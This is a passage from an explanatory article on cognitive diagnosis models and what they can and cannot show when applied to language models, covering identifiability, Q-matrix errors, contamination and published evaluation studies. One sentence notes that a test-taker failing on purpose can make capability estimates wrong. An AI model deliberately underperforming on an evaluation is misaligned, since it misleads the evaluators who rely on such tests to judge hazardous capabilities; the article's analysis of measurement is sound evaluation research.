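When they simulated answers from the log-linear model with a hierarchy and analyzed them with DINA, DINA's "and" rule hid the hierarchy. They therefore recommend starting with the general model.

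### Addition and multiplication

The simplest hierarchy has one arrow, from addition (A) to multiplication (M). It allows three states: neither skill, A only, and A with M. Suppose each state has a prior probability of 1/3, and a pupil answers one problem that requires only addition, with a slip rate of 10 percent and a guess rate of 20 percent. Bayes' rule gives the updated (posterior) probabilities in the last two columns.

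| State | Prior | Chance of a right answer | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| A and M | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The probability that the pupil can multiply, P(M), starts at 33 percent. It rises to 45 percent after a right answer and falls to 10 percent after a wrong one. More addition problems with the same error rates make the difference larger. After n answers that are all right or all wrong,

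P(M) = 1 / (2 + (2/9)ⁿ) if all are right, and P(M) = 1 / (2 + 8ⁿ) if all are wrong.

| Number of addition problems | P(M) if all right | P(M) if all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.488 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.497 | 0.002 |

Wrong answers to addition problems lower P(M) toward zero, but right answers can't raise it above 50 percent. This is because the last two states, "A only" and "A and M", predict the same answers, as in the long-division example. A single multiplication problem would help distinguish them. If the pupil had already solved one addition problem and the multiplication problem had the same error rates, a right answer would raise P(M) from 45 to 79 percent and a wrong one would lower it to 9 percent.

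*Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying, 2013) proves the general version of this for DINA. Two profiles are *separable* if they lead to different probabilities of some set of answers. If they aren't, any difference between their posterior probabilities comes entirely from the prior. When a test has no multiplication problems, the multiplication column of its Q-matrix is all zeros, so profiles that differ only in multiplication aren't separable.

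P(M) can therefore be no higher than the prior share of pupils who can multiply among those who can add. A perfect score on addition gives an estimate of nearly 90 percent if nine in ten pupils who can add can also multiply, but nearly 10 percent if only one in ten can. Items on prerequisites can rule out a higher skill but never confirm it. For a hazardous target skill, an estimate of 90 percent after perfect answers on the prerequisites would only reflect the evaluators' prior assumption about how many models with those prerequisites also have the skill.

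The conclusion about failure depends on the arrow. Without it, "M only" would be a fourth state. If all four states were equally likely at the start, P(M) would stay at 50 percent however many addition problems the pupil got right or wrong. The arrow could also have a few exceptions. If one in twenty of the pupils who can't add has memorized the times tables and can multiply, repeated failures on addition would push P(M) toward 5 percent but not below it.

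The estimate also depends on the slip rate. With these error rates, a wrong answer is stronger evidence than a right one, whereas in ALEKS a right answer is stronger. A wrong answer multiplies the odds that a pupil can't add by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, while a right answer multiplies the odds that the pupil can add by only 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. If the problem is so badly worded that half of the pupils who can add still fail it, a wrong answer lowers P(M) only to 28 percent. A tester who still assumed a 10 percent slip rate would report a P(M) of 10 percent.

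### Where the numbers come from

In the example, the slip rate, the guess rate and the prior were given. In practice, testers usually have to estimate all three from the same answers. A common method is *expectation-maximization*, which alternates between estimating who knows what and estimating the error rates.

Suppose 100 pupils answer the addition problem, and 70 get it right. With the starting values above, each pupil who got it right has a 90 percent chance of being able to add, and each of the others has a 20 percent chance. The expected number who can add is 70 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.2 = 69. Of these 69, an expected 6 got the problem wrong, so the new slip rate is 6/69, or about 9 percent. Of the other 31, an expected 7 got it right, so the new guess rate is 7/31, or about 23 percent. The new share of pupils who can add is 69 percent. The tester repeats the calculation with the new values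 until the values stop changing. A real test needs many problems, because different combinations of slip, guess and mastery rates can produce the same 70 right answers to one problem.

The 69 pupils who can add divide equally between "A only" and "A and M" because the prior divided them equally, and repeating the calculation never changes this division. If the tester had started with twice as many pupils in one state as in the other, the final estimate would keep that ratio. Zhang and colleagues show that, when the Q-matrix and error rates are known, enough data will determine the combined share of a group of inseparable profiles, but no amount will determine how that share divides within the group.

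This problem can produce strange results even on ordinary tests. In a well-known set of answers to fraction subtraction problems, DINA often classifies people who got everything wrong as having most of the skills. Zhang and colleagues trace such results partly to skills that appear in the Q-matrix only alongside others. If every problem that requires borrowing also requires a common denominator, a pupil who can't find common denominators will fail them all, whether or not they can borrow. Those failures provide no evidence about borrowing, so if most pupils in the prior can borrow, the model will estimate that this pupil probably can too.

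The calculation also requires a lot of computation as the number of skills grows, because it adds up probabilities over every possible profile. Twenty skills have more than a million possible profiles. Prerequisites reduce the number of profiles, as they did for ALEKS. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* avoids the sum by estimating each language model's profile directly.

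Bayesian estimation is an alternative in which a computer draws thousands of plausible sets of values instead of searching for a single best one. Hsu, Chen and Wu (2023), in *Using a Bayesian Estimation to Examine Attribute Hierarchies*, demonstrate it on the answers of 544 American eighth-graders to 12 mathematics problems. They compare four possible structures for three attributes: whole numbers, fractions, and data and probability. They justify the Bayesian approach partly by an earlier finding that correct and incorrect hierarchies fit almost equally well under maximum likelihood, the usual best-fit approach. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a prerequisite graph is right, and an incorrect hierarchy can give test-takers the wrong profiles.

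The prior can also assume that skills depend on a general ability. In the *higher-order* version of DINA, which Zhang and colleagues describe, a person of ability θ has mastered attribute k with probability σ(b_k + a_kθ), where σ is the same function as in item response theory. Strong pupils are then likely to have mastered many skills, including ones that the test doesn't cover. But, as with a question's difficulty in item response theory, the values of a and b for multiplication can't be estimated from answers to addition problems.

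## What has to be true before such an estimate can be believed?

A diagnostic model produces an estimate for every skill in its Q-matrix, even a skill that no item tests. The credibility of an estimate depends on how the test was designed, who took it, and what the items actually measure. It also depends on honest effort, since a test-taker who fails on purpose can make the estimate wrong even when the design is perfect.

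### Enough items for every skill

A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data would settle its value. Suppose a test covers one skill, addition, and each problem has its own slip and guess rates. With one problem, the tester has three unknowns (the slip rate, the guess rate and the share of pupils who can add) but only one observation, the share of right answers. With two problems, there are five unknowns, and the four possible answer patterns give only three independent frequencies. With three problems, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies.

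Matching counts don't prove that three problems are enough, but Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, worked out the exact requirements for DINA. When skills have no prerequisites, the error rates and the share of test-takers with each profile are identifiable if the Q-matrix meets these conditions, and not otherwise:

- Every skill has at least one item that requires that skill and no other. A Q-matrix with this property is called *complete*.
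- At least three items require each skill.
- After the tester sets aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two skills appear in exactly the same remaining items.

A test with one addition problem, one subtraction problem and eight problems that require both would break the last condition. Gu and Xu simulated 100,000 test-takers on such a test, with a true guess rate of 20 percent on every item. Two solutions fit the answers equally well, and adding more test-takers would not have shown which was correct. In one, the guess rates of the two single-skill items were about 20 percent each, and in the other they were 32 and 5 percent.

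Prerequisites reduce the number of items a test needs. In their work on hierarchies, Gu and Xu show that an unconnected skill still needs three items, while a skill at the start or end of a chain needs two and a skill in the middle needs one. A chain from addition to multiplication to exponents would therefore need five items. Completeness also changes slightly, because an item for multiplication may now require addition as well. But under any hierarchy, every skill must still have an item that requires it and nothing beyond its prerequisites.

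A target skill usually comes at the end of a chain, so it would need two items of its own, but it has none if nobody may test it. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) shows that, under DINA without a hierarchy, an incomplete Q-matrix leaves some profiles impossible to separate whatever the error rates are, not just for a few unusual values.

The answers also can't confirm that one skill is a prerequisite for another that was never tested, as with Templin and Bradshaw's test, and even testing the second skill may not be enough. If every multiplication problem also requires addition, a pupil who can multiply but not add will fail them all, just like a pupil who can do neither. Gu and Xu prove that recovering an arbitrary skill hierarchy from answers requires items that test each skill by itself.

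Simulations can understate the effect of leaving a skill untested. Cai, Tu and Ding (2018), in *Theorems and Methods of a Complete Q Matrix With Attribute Hierarchies*, simulated 1,000 test-takers and 30 items for a chain of six skills. With a complete test, the DINA model classified the last skill correctly for 98.5 percent of test-takers. Without any item on that skill, the figure fell to 85.4 percent. Declaring that nobody had mastered the skill would have been right about 86 percent of the time, because the simulation made the chain's seven possible profiles equally common and only one of them includes the last skill.

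An evaluator can still produce an estimate by setting the missing quantities in advance, perhaps from a secure direct test of a few earlier models. The estimate's accuracy then depends on how well those models represent the new one.

### A correct Q-matrix

Suppose experts record 3 + 4 − 1 as requiring only addition. Pupils who can add but not subtract will usually fail it, and the diagnostic model will count their failures as evidence that they can't add. *Examining DIF in the Context of CDMs When the Q-Matrix Is Misspecified* reviews simulation studies that found errors of this kind. When a question's row omitted a required skill, the diagnostic model misclassified whole groups of test-takers whose profiles involved that skill. Overall accuracy fell only a little because each group was small. Even a small drop could be serious in a safety test, because the few models with an unusual profile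 may be the ones that matter.

Small samples made the estimates worse, especially for items that require several skills. *Applying GenAI to Optimize Q-Matrix Construction for Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment* reports that Q-matrix errors can also make separate skills look highly correlated, and testers may then wrongly merge them.

Language models can now draft Q-matrices. In *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026) gave four models, most of them small, 11 fraction-subtraction problems and a list of four skills, such as borrowing and simplifying. In one procedure, the model filled in the matrix directly. In the other, it solved each problem in written steps and labeled each step with a skill, and the researchers built the matrix from the labels. The researchers repeated each setting 100 times, producing 2,000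 matrices, and took a majority vote within each setting.

On average, the direct matrices disagreed with a published expert matrix on about five of 44 entries (87.7 percent agreement), and the rebuilt ones on about eight (80.9 percent agreement). Many of the disagreements in the rebuilt matrices came from how the models labeled their steps. For example, a model would borrow from the whole number in a step it had labeled as something else.

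The expert matrix is not a perfect standard, and two common statistical checks flagged three of its entries as doubtful. One matrix rebuilt from the steps of DeepSeek V4 Flash differed from it in eight entries, yet fit the answers of 536 people very slightly better under DINA. Under the more general G-DINA model, the two matrices gave the same skill profile to only 64 percent of those people. The diagnoses of the other 36 percent therefore depended on a choice between two matrices that fit almost equally well. None of the 2,000 matrices met the identifiability conditions for unconnected skills, and neither did the expert matrix, in which every item that required borrowing also required basic subtraction.

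### Independent errors and a stable state

Diagnostic models multiply the probabilities of separate answers, which is valid only if errors are independent once the profile is known. *Position*, the paper by Jo and Wilson on theories of capability, argues that AI systems systematically violate the assumptions behind such models. Jo and Wilson accept that a language model's errors are typically independent from one question to the next. Their objection is that many errors aren't random, because wording, settings and surrounding text shift performance in consistent ways. They write the score on question i as

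φ_i = θ_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε_i,

where θ_i is the model's underlying capability on the question and ε_i is random error. The terms between them are the effects of the phrasing x_i, of settings h such as the randomness of the output, and of the context c, which includes any standing instructions.

If every question shares the same settings and instructions, those effects don't average out over a longer test. Return to the three equally likely states in the addition and multiplication example, with a slip rate of 10 percent and a guess rate of 20 percent. Three wrong answers on addition lowered the probability of multiplication to 0.2 percent. Now suppose that slips come all at once, because one time in ten the instructions lead the test-taker to write every answer in a form that the grader rejects. Three wrong answers then have probability 0.8³ = 0.512 if the test-taker can't add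 and 0.1 if it can, so the probability of multiplication is

0.1 / (0.512 + 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.14.

An evaluator who assumed independence would report a figure about seventy times too low. Asking the questions again with different wording, formats and instructions can expose such a fault. Testers can also look for correlations between items that remain after the diagnostic model has accounted for the skills. However, a fault that lowers one AI model's score on every item can look like a lack of skill.

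The calculation also treats the test-taker's skills as fixed during the test. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption is breaking down for AI systems, which change through updates and can learn from material in a conversation. Evaluators can, however, keep a fixed copy of a model and ask each question in a new conversation, so that it always starts from the same state. This fails if a company updates the model without changing its name, or if a software agent keeps notes between tasks. Repeating some early questions at the end would help to reveal a change.

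### Test-takers who resemble a random sample

Testers estimate error rates and prior probabilities from earlier test-takers, whom they usually treat as a random sample. Language models fit this assumption poorly because developers release several sizes and versions of one system, others build variants from the same published weights, and many companies train on much of the same text.

There are also few models to test. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, gave 37 models, 12 of them from OpenAI, questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. They dropped eight models that had too many missing answers, some caused by safety filters. With 428 usable questions and only 29 models left, they couldn't run the standard test of whether the subject areas measure separate abilities. By comparison, *Applying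 the M2 Statistic to Evaluate the Fit of Diagnostic Classification Models* tries out a check for Q-matrix errors on samples of 1,000 to 4,000 simulated test-takers.

Adding close relatives to the sample helps less than the count implies. Suppose that 100 models come from ten families of ten, and that mastery of a skill has a correlation of 0.5 between two members of the same family. A standard formula from survey sampling gives an effective sample size of

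100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18.

The data behind the estimate may also come from the wrong population of models. If one in ten earlier models with the prerequisites had the target skill, the share could be much higher among models trained in a new way. A useful check is to leave out a whole model family, fit the diagnostic model to the others and see how well it predicts the missing family's answers. Leaving out models at random is a weaker check because other models from the same families stay in the sample.

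### Items that measure the same skill in everyone

A word problem about cricket scores may be harder for pupils who don't know the game, even if their arithmetic is as good as anyone's. Testers call this *differential item functioning*: test-takers with the same skill have different chances of success because they belong to different groups. Its absence is *measurement invariance*, which *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) defines, in effect, as

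P(answer | skill, group) = P(answer | skill).

An evaluator who takes error rates from human pupils and applies them to a language model assumes invariance between people and models. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023) gives some reason to doubt that assumption. It found that ChatGPT and physics students did about equally well on all but one of the test's seven learning objectives. But their results on individual questions often differed markedly, and ChatGPT got some questions right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. The average for each objective hid these differences, which matter because a diagnostic model works from individual questions. ChatGPT has changed greatly since 2023, so the study is better evidence of how invariance can fail than of how current models perform.

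The same test item can also reflect a trait more strongly in one language model than in another. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had four models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire as simulated people. Between any two models, 16 to 22 of the items differed significantly in how strongly they reflected the trait they were supposed to measure. Personality items have no right answers, so this is only weak evidence about tests of skill.

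In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) measured differential item functioning on questions that do have right answers. They gave about 100 models, all under 20 billion parameters, translated versions of the same mathematics problems and general-knowledge questions, and estimated each item's difficulty in each language. To put these estimates on a common scale, they used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages. They then checked whether each remaining item was harder or easier than in English. They traced the differences to particular items, not to some languages being harder overall. Some of the 250 mathematics problems kept nearly the same difficulty ranking in every language, while others moved across almost the whole range.

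This comparison was between languages, with the same models in each, so it doesn't show how often items work differently across model families. Poor translations may explain some of the shifts, but some problems moved a long way in the ranking even though translation leaves their arithmetic unchanged. An item's discrimination was even less stable than its difficulty. On a scale where 1 means that the items rank identically in every language, agreement on the mathematics problems was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination in the two-parameter model.

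Faulty answer keys can have the same effect. Truong and colleagues report errors in about 8.8 percent of the items in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. One key accepted "$7" but not "$7.00", which penalizes any model that habitually writes the cents. They also report that removing the faulty items moved DeepSeek-R1 from ninth to second place among eleven models and raised its score from 80.9 to 94.6 percent. Removal alone can't explain that rise, because even if the model had failed every faulty item, its new score would be only 80.9 / 91.2, or 88.7 percent.

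### Memorized questions

A model that has seen a question and its answer in training can answer correctly without having the skill. This is called *contamination*, and it breaks invariance because the question becomes easier only for models that have seen it. DINA can't account for this because it gives each question a single guess rate that applies to every model. In the addition example, a right answer multiplied the odds of mastery by 4.5, but it should leave the odds unchanged if the model memorized the answer and would have given it with or without the skill.

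In a safety test, memorized prerequisite questions mostly make a model look too capable, which is the safer mistake. But memorization can also make a model look less capable than it is. If many earlier models had memorized an item, the estimated guess rate might rise from 20 to 60 percent. A correct answer from a new model that has the skill would then multiply its estimated odds of having the skill by only 1.5.

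One way to check for memorization is to change the numbers in a problem while keeping its structure. Zhang, Jin and Xue did this because the fraction problems and their expert Q-matrix had been public for years, so the language models might have remembered the matrix. The models still largely agreed with the experts after the change, although memory could still explain the results of Claude Haiku 4.5 at its least random settings. The check is harder to apply to factual questions, which have no numbers to change. Remembering a fact is also part of knowing it, so evaluators have to distinguish a model that knows the fact from one that remembers only which option was marked correct.

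### Construct validity

A test could meet all of these conditions and still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures what testers intend it to measure. Truong and colleagues cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, about 22 percent of which had no definition of what they measured.

Jo and Wilson argue that evaluators can't avoid this problem by just reporting scores. To treat a score as evidence of capability, evaluators must assume something about how capability produces answers, and different assumptions lead to different conclusions. For example, two pupils can be equal when judged by their average scores but not when judged by a diagnostic model. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state their theory of capability openly, and they offer an "Evaluation Card" for recording and defending such choices.

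They concede that no theory is strictly better than the others, so an evaluator could fill in the card carefully and still choose a bad theory. Their treatment of phrasing assumes that its effects average to zero over all the natural ways of asking a question, but nobody knows what that full range is, and a benchmark usually includes only one phrasing of each question. The theories they discuss also come from research on people, and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* argues for developing tests specifically for AI instead. Truong and colleagues leave safety evaluation out of their framework because the correct response can depend on context and values. That is a good reason for caution when judging whether a model should have refused a request, but a weaker one when testing whether it knows chemistry.

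Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to test validity with data. Social scientists often use *latent factor models*, which explain many scores by a few underlying abilities. Kearns argues that when researchers apply these to language models, the main ability they find is often a proxy for the language model's size. Computer scientists use *scaling laws*, which predict performance from size but ignore measurement error. Kearns combines the two approaches in a *structured capabilities model*, in which size influences several capabilities, and those capabilities and measurement error together determine the scores. On results from a public leaderboard of language models, the combined model fit better than a latent factor model by measures that reward simplicity, and it predicted scores on held-out tasks better than the scaling-law approach.

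If larger models are better at everything, their scores on subtraction and long division will rise together even if neither skill depends on the other. Sharma and colleagues report that a single general factor accounts for 99.8 percent of the common variance in answers to Humanity's Last Exam. This is weak evidence that separate skills explain almost nothing, because their formula treats everything outside the general factor as unique to each question and so gives a high figure for almost any long test. With 428 questions, each correlated only 0.3 with the general factor, it would give about 98 percent. Their estimates of ability in four large subject areas are more informative. These correlate with overall ability at 0.81 to 0.87, which is high but leaves some room for differences between subjects.

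Kearns's approach relies on model size, which many companies don't disclose for their leading models. Size is also a poorer guide when models differ in their training data and in how long they reason before answering. Predicting held-out benchmark tasks shows only that the estimated capabilities carry over to other benchmarks. To check whether they carry over to a hazardous skill, someone would have to measure that skill directly in at least some models.

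## What happened when these models were applied to language models?

That check is easy with harmless subjects, because researchers can hold back some of the questions, predict how a language model will answer them, and compare the predictions with its real answers. Most of the published work applies diagnostic and related models to harmless subjects such as mathematics, accounting and general science. One project also included questions testing weapons-related knowledge.

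### Too many profiles to count

In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu fitted DINA to the answers of 2,765 language models on 903 mathematics problems. In DINA, a problem requires every skill listed for it. The problems come from the hardest level of MATH, a public set of competition problems, and the answers come from a public leaderboard. The researchers began with 4,491 language models and 1,324 problems, then dropped every model and problem with a success rate below 5 percent. They divided the remaining problems among 28 skills.

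Twenty-eight skills allow 2²⁸ profiles, or about 268 million. Expectation-maximization, the usual method, must evaluate every profile for every test-taker, which here would take about 742 billion calculations per round, each covering up to 903 answers. It also estimates what share of test-takers has each profile, and 2,765 language models are too few for that because they can occupy only a tiny fraction of the 268 million profiles.

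Liu, Xu and Gu instead estimate each language model's profile directly, one skill at a time. Their algorithm starts from a provisional profile and compares how well the answers fit with one skill switched on and off, holding the other 27 fixed. If Δ is the gain in log-likelihood from switching the skill on, the algorithm switches it on with probability σ(Δ). One pass through a profile takes 28 comparisons, after which the algorithm updates the slip and guess rates and starts again. On simulated data with 3,000 test-takers, 2,000 problems and 30 skills, the whole procedure took about seven minutes.

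### From the text of a problem to a Q-matrix

A Q-matrix for 903 problems and 28 skills has 25,284 entries, too many for experts to fill in comfortably by hand, so Liu, Xu and Gu used *text embeddings* to make a first draft. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts about similar things get similar lists. They embedded each problem together with its worked solution, compressed each list to 20 numbers, and grouped neighboring problems into 28 clusters of at least ten. They counted each cluster as one skill, so every problem started with exactly one skill, and used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to suggest a name for each.

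The algorithm then uses the pupils' answers to revise the draft, starting with a 90 percent chance that each entry is right. Suppose the draft says that 2 × 6 + 5 requires only multiplication. Requiring addition as well would change the expected results only for pupils who can multiply but can't add. With a slip rate of 10 percent and a guess rate of 20 percent, such a pupil fails with probability 0.8 if the problem requires addition and 0.1 if it doesn't. Each failure by one of these pupils therefore multiplies the odds that it requires addition by 8. Those odds start at 1 to 9, so two failures raise them to 64 to 9, or about 7 to 1, and the algorithm will probably list addition as a required skill.

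This kind of correction requires pupils who can multiply but can't add. If addition is a strict prerequisite of multiplication, no such pupils exist, and the answers can't be used to correct that entry.

Some of the real revisions make sense. For a problem that asks for the shortest distance from the origin to a parabola, the draft listed only the skill "range of functions". The revision based on the data added "solve equations", which the solution does involve. Other revisions look accidental, such as adding "game theory with integers" to a problem about summing the odd integers between 500 and 700. The researchers themselves call that addition noise.

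### What the mastery profiles showed

On average, the language models were strongest on common divisors and integer constraints, with an estimated mastery of 0.50 for each, and weakest on modular arithmetic, at 0.31. The pattern varied by model family. The Qwen models were fairly even across topics, mostly between 0.55 and 0.75, while the DeepSeek models averaged 0.58 on common divisors but only 0.20 on vectors.

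Newer versions of a model family usually showed higher mastery, but Llama was an exception. The Llama 2 models in the sample solved 28.5 percent of the problems, while the original Llama 3 models solved only 12.1 percent. The 5 percent cutoff may be responsible, since it could have removed the weak Llama 2 models and left an unusually strong group. The sample is also less varied than its size implies. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* that most of the thousands of models on this leaderboard are adaptations of a small set of base models.

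Ranking the language models by average mastery gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Liu, Xu and Gu take this as support for their estimates, and it would be worrying if the two disagreed. But anyone who only wants a ranking could use accuracy. The skill profiles are useful if the differences between skills are real, and Liu, Xu and Gu don't check those differences against held-out answers.

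One reason to doubt the finer detail is that a single failure is weak evidence of a missing skill. A language model with every skill that a problem requires solves it only about half the time, on average, while one that lacks a skill solves it 15 percent of the time. With those rates, one failure multiplies the odds that a required skill is missing by less than 2, compared with 8 in the arithmetic example, so ruling out a skill would take many failures.

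The other reason comes from the researchers' own simulations of 3,000 test-takers, with 30 skills and 1,000 problems. They set the success rates at 70 percent for test-takers with the required skills and 30 percent for those without them. The method got 98 percent of individual skills right, but it got the complete profile right for only about 61 percent of the test-takers. The real test had fewer problems and a slightly smaller gap between the two success rates, and language models may not follow DINA as the simulated test-takers did.

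### Equal totals in accounting

*From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly what a total score can hide. The researchers took 70 accounting concepts from the syllabus of China's certified public accountant exam. Three annotators with finance training wrote three questions for each concept and checked one another's labels. The researchers then gave the 210 questions to 30 language models, ten times each, and estimated every model's mastery of every concept. Their statistical method is related to DINA but different, because it breaks the table of answers and the Q-matrix into a shared set of hidden skills.

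Gemini 2.5 Pro and one version of Doubao, a Chinese model, both scored 84 percent, but the estimates put Gemini ahead on leases and contingencies, and Doubao ahead on investment, financing and working capital. GLM-4 had a mastery probability above 0.9 on 40 concepts, the most of any model, but answered only 63 percent of the questions correctly. The Doubao model exceeded 0.9 on only 34 concepts, despite its higher score.

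Kuang and colleagues also labeled 101 accounting questions from an older benchmark, FinEval, with the same concepts. The questions covered only 38 of the 70 concepts, and 13 questions tested commercial law. A model that knew commercial law well could score highly on FinEval's questions without being tested on any of the 32 missing concepts.

The evidence that the diagnoses are correct is thin. In the researchers' main case study, the method diagnosed Claude 3.5 as lacking two concepts, but the model had failed all six questions on them, which a reader could have seen from the raw answers. Five auditing experts later labeled those six questions and mostly agreed on the concepts, which supports the Q-matrix more than it supports the statistics. The method also reproduced 94 percent of the answers, against 75 percent for the best rival, but the researchers had fit it to those same answers, and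 a flexible enough method can reproduce the data it was fit to without being able to predict new answers.

### Predicting answers to new mathematics questions

In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) did hold questions back. They tested 41 language models on three mathematics benchmarks and labelled each question with the abilities it requires, from a list of 35. Some are areas of knowledge, such as algebra, and others are kinds of thinking, such as solving a problem in several steps. A language model wrote most of the Q-matrix. Experts reviewed the full list of abilities and spot-checked a tenth of the labels.

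They used *multidimensional item response theory*, which gives each test-taker a level on every ability where DINA gives only a yes or a no. A common version for two abilities is

P(correct) = σ(a(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − b)).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the test-taker's abilities, k₁ and k₂ are how heavily the question draws on each, and a and b are the question's discrimination and difficulty, as before. In this version a pupil who is very good at addition can make up for being poor at multiplication, so a low level on one ability no longer rules out success. DINA and prerequisite graphs don't allow this. Zhang and colleagues replaced the simple sum with a neural network in which more of an ability can never lower the predicted chance of success.

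They estimated abilities from 90 percent of a benchmark's questions and predicted the answers to the rest. For the remaining questions they knew only the ability labels, so they set every difficulty and discrimination to the same neutral value. The AUROC, calculated separately for each language model, averaged above 0.81 on all three benchmarks. When they estimated abilities on one benchmark and predicted answers on another, it averaged between 0.77 and 0.81. Repeating the procedure within ordinary subject questions gave 0.77 for chemistry, 0.79 for physics and 0.78 for computer science.

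The paper compares these results with 0.50 for a language model's overall accuracy, 0.50 for item response theory with a single ability, and about 0.49 for random guesses. The first two baselines use only the model's overall level and nothing about a new question, so they give every question the same prediction, which always scores 0.50. The comparison therefore shows that the labels carry information, but not how much of it concerns the particular language model. As with ALEKS, some of it probably concerns which questions are hard for everybody. Predictions from how *other* language models did on questions with the same labels would have been a more demanding baseline.

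Some evidence supports the estimates of separate abilities. Nineteen of the 35 abilities had more than ten questions on every benchmark, and for 14 of those 19, the estimates from every pair of benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.5. But general strength in mathematics would also produce some of that agreement. The abilities with the fewest questions had the weakest results.

Forty-one language models may also be too few. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions modeled on real benchmarks. In these simulations, slower, classical estimation could become unworkable on large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings and question estimates when there were few language models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve. The simulations didn't test the method used in *Beyond Scores*, but that paper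 also used a small set of language models.

### Rating what a question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) estimates a new question's difficulty from the question itself, which is less crude than setting it to a neutral value. The researchers wrote 18 rating scales, most of which run from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for very high demand. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover broad branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long a task is. A nineteenth rating measures how hard the answer is to guess. A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

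This method, called ADeLe, describes language models on the same scales. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict success on individual questions from the 19 ratings. They compared this approach with a random forest that used word embeddings of the question, and with a small Llama model trained to predict success from the question's text.

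The averages below are AUROCs and give more weight to the stronger language models.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The 19 ratings did no better than the trained Llama on familiar tasks, but they did better when the researchers kept whole tasks or whole benchmarks out of the training data. The predicted probabilities also stayed fairly well calibrated, with an average error of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks.

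The drop on new benchmarks was larger for language models built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 still often succeeded at the highest rated demands. Such a shortage is a problem for testing current language models, which are much stronger than o1, because if a model passes nearly everything, you can't tell from its answers where its ability ends.

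The work has since appeared in *Nature*. Microsoft's website summary, *ADeLe*, reports about 88 percent accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 will perform on new tasks. In the preprint, however, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, and its AUROC on new tasks is 0.85. An AUROC of 0.88 also doesn't mean that 88 percent of predictions are right. GPT-4o answered 71 percent of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would already be 71 percent accurate.

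*LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (Shang, Tang and He, 2026) reports a failure similar to that of word embeddings on new benchmarks. It combined multidimensional item response theory with text embeddings across 11 kinds of test, including factual recall and mathematics. The predictions were good within one kind of test. From one kind to another, the method could still often predict which language models would do better on a given question, but its predictions of which questions a given model would get right were close to chance. Even these results overstate the method's typical performance, because the paper reports the 90th percentile of its AUROCs instead of the average.

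*Beyond Scores* had more success predicting across benchmarks, but all three of its benchmarks were in mathematics. Together, the three studies suggest that predictions are more accurate on new questions when those questions resemble the old ones, or when someone has described both sets by the abilities they require; similar wording seems less useful.

### Borrowing the answers of other language models

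Researchers can also use question difficulties estimated from older language models to assess a new one. Krumdick and colleagues collected the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They repeatedly set aside ten models and estimated the questions' properties from all the answers of the other 55. Each of the ten then answered questions chosen one by one to be as informative as possible, and the researchers predicted its scores on tasks it hadn't attempted. The average error across 112 such tasks was under 7 percentage points after 16 questions and under 6 after 128.

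Although this took very little effort and the new models hadn't attempted those tasks, the researchers needed answers from 55 other language models to estimate what the tasks required. The main analysis also excludes reasoning models, although a preliminary analysis suggested that the results would apply to them too.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, uses a similar idea to audit benchmarks. It analyzes the answers of 100 language models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Ten of the benchmarks concern safety, including WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge. The method found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety, without information about what each benchmark was for. It correctly predicted 79 percent of held-back answers, compared with 70 percent for a baseline that assumes a model does as well on each question as on the whole benchmark.

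The gain of 9 points shows that differences between questions matter. However, the plain average was slightly better at ranking language models on held-back questions. Two broad dimensions are also too few to diagnose individual skills. None of the language models was newer than March 2025.

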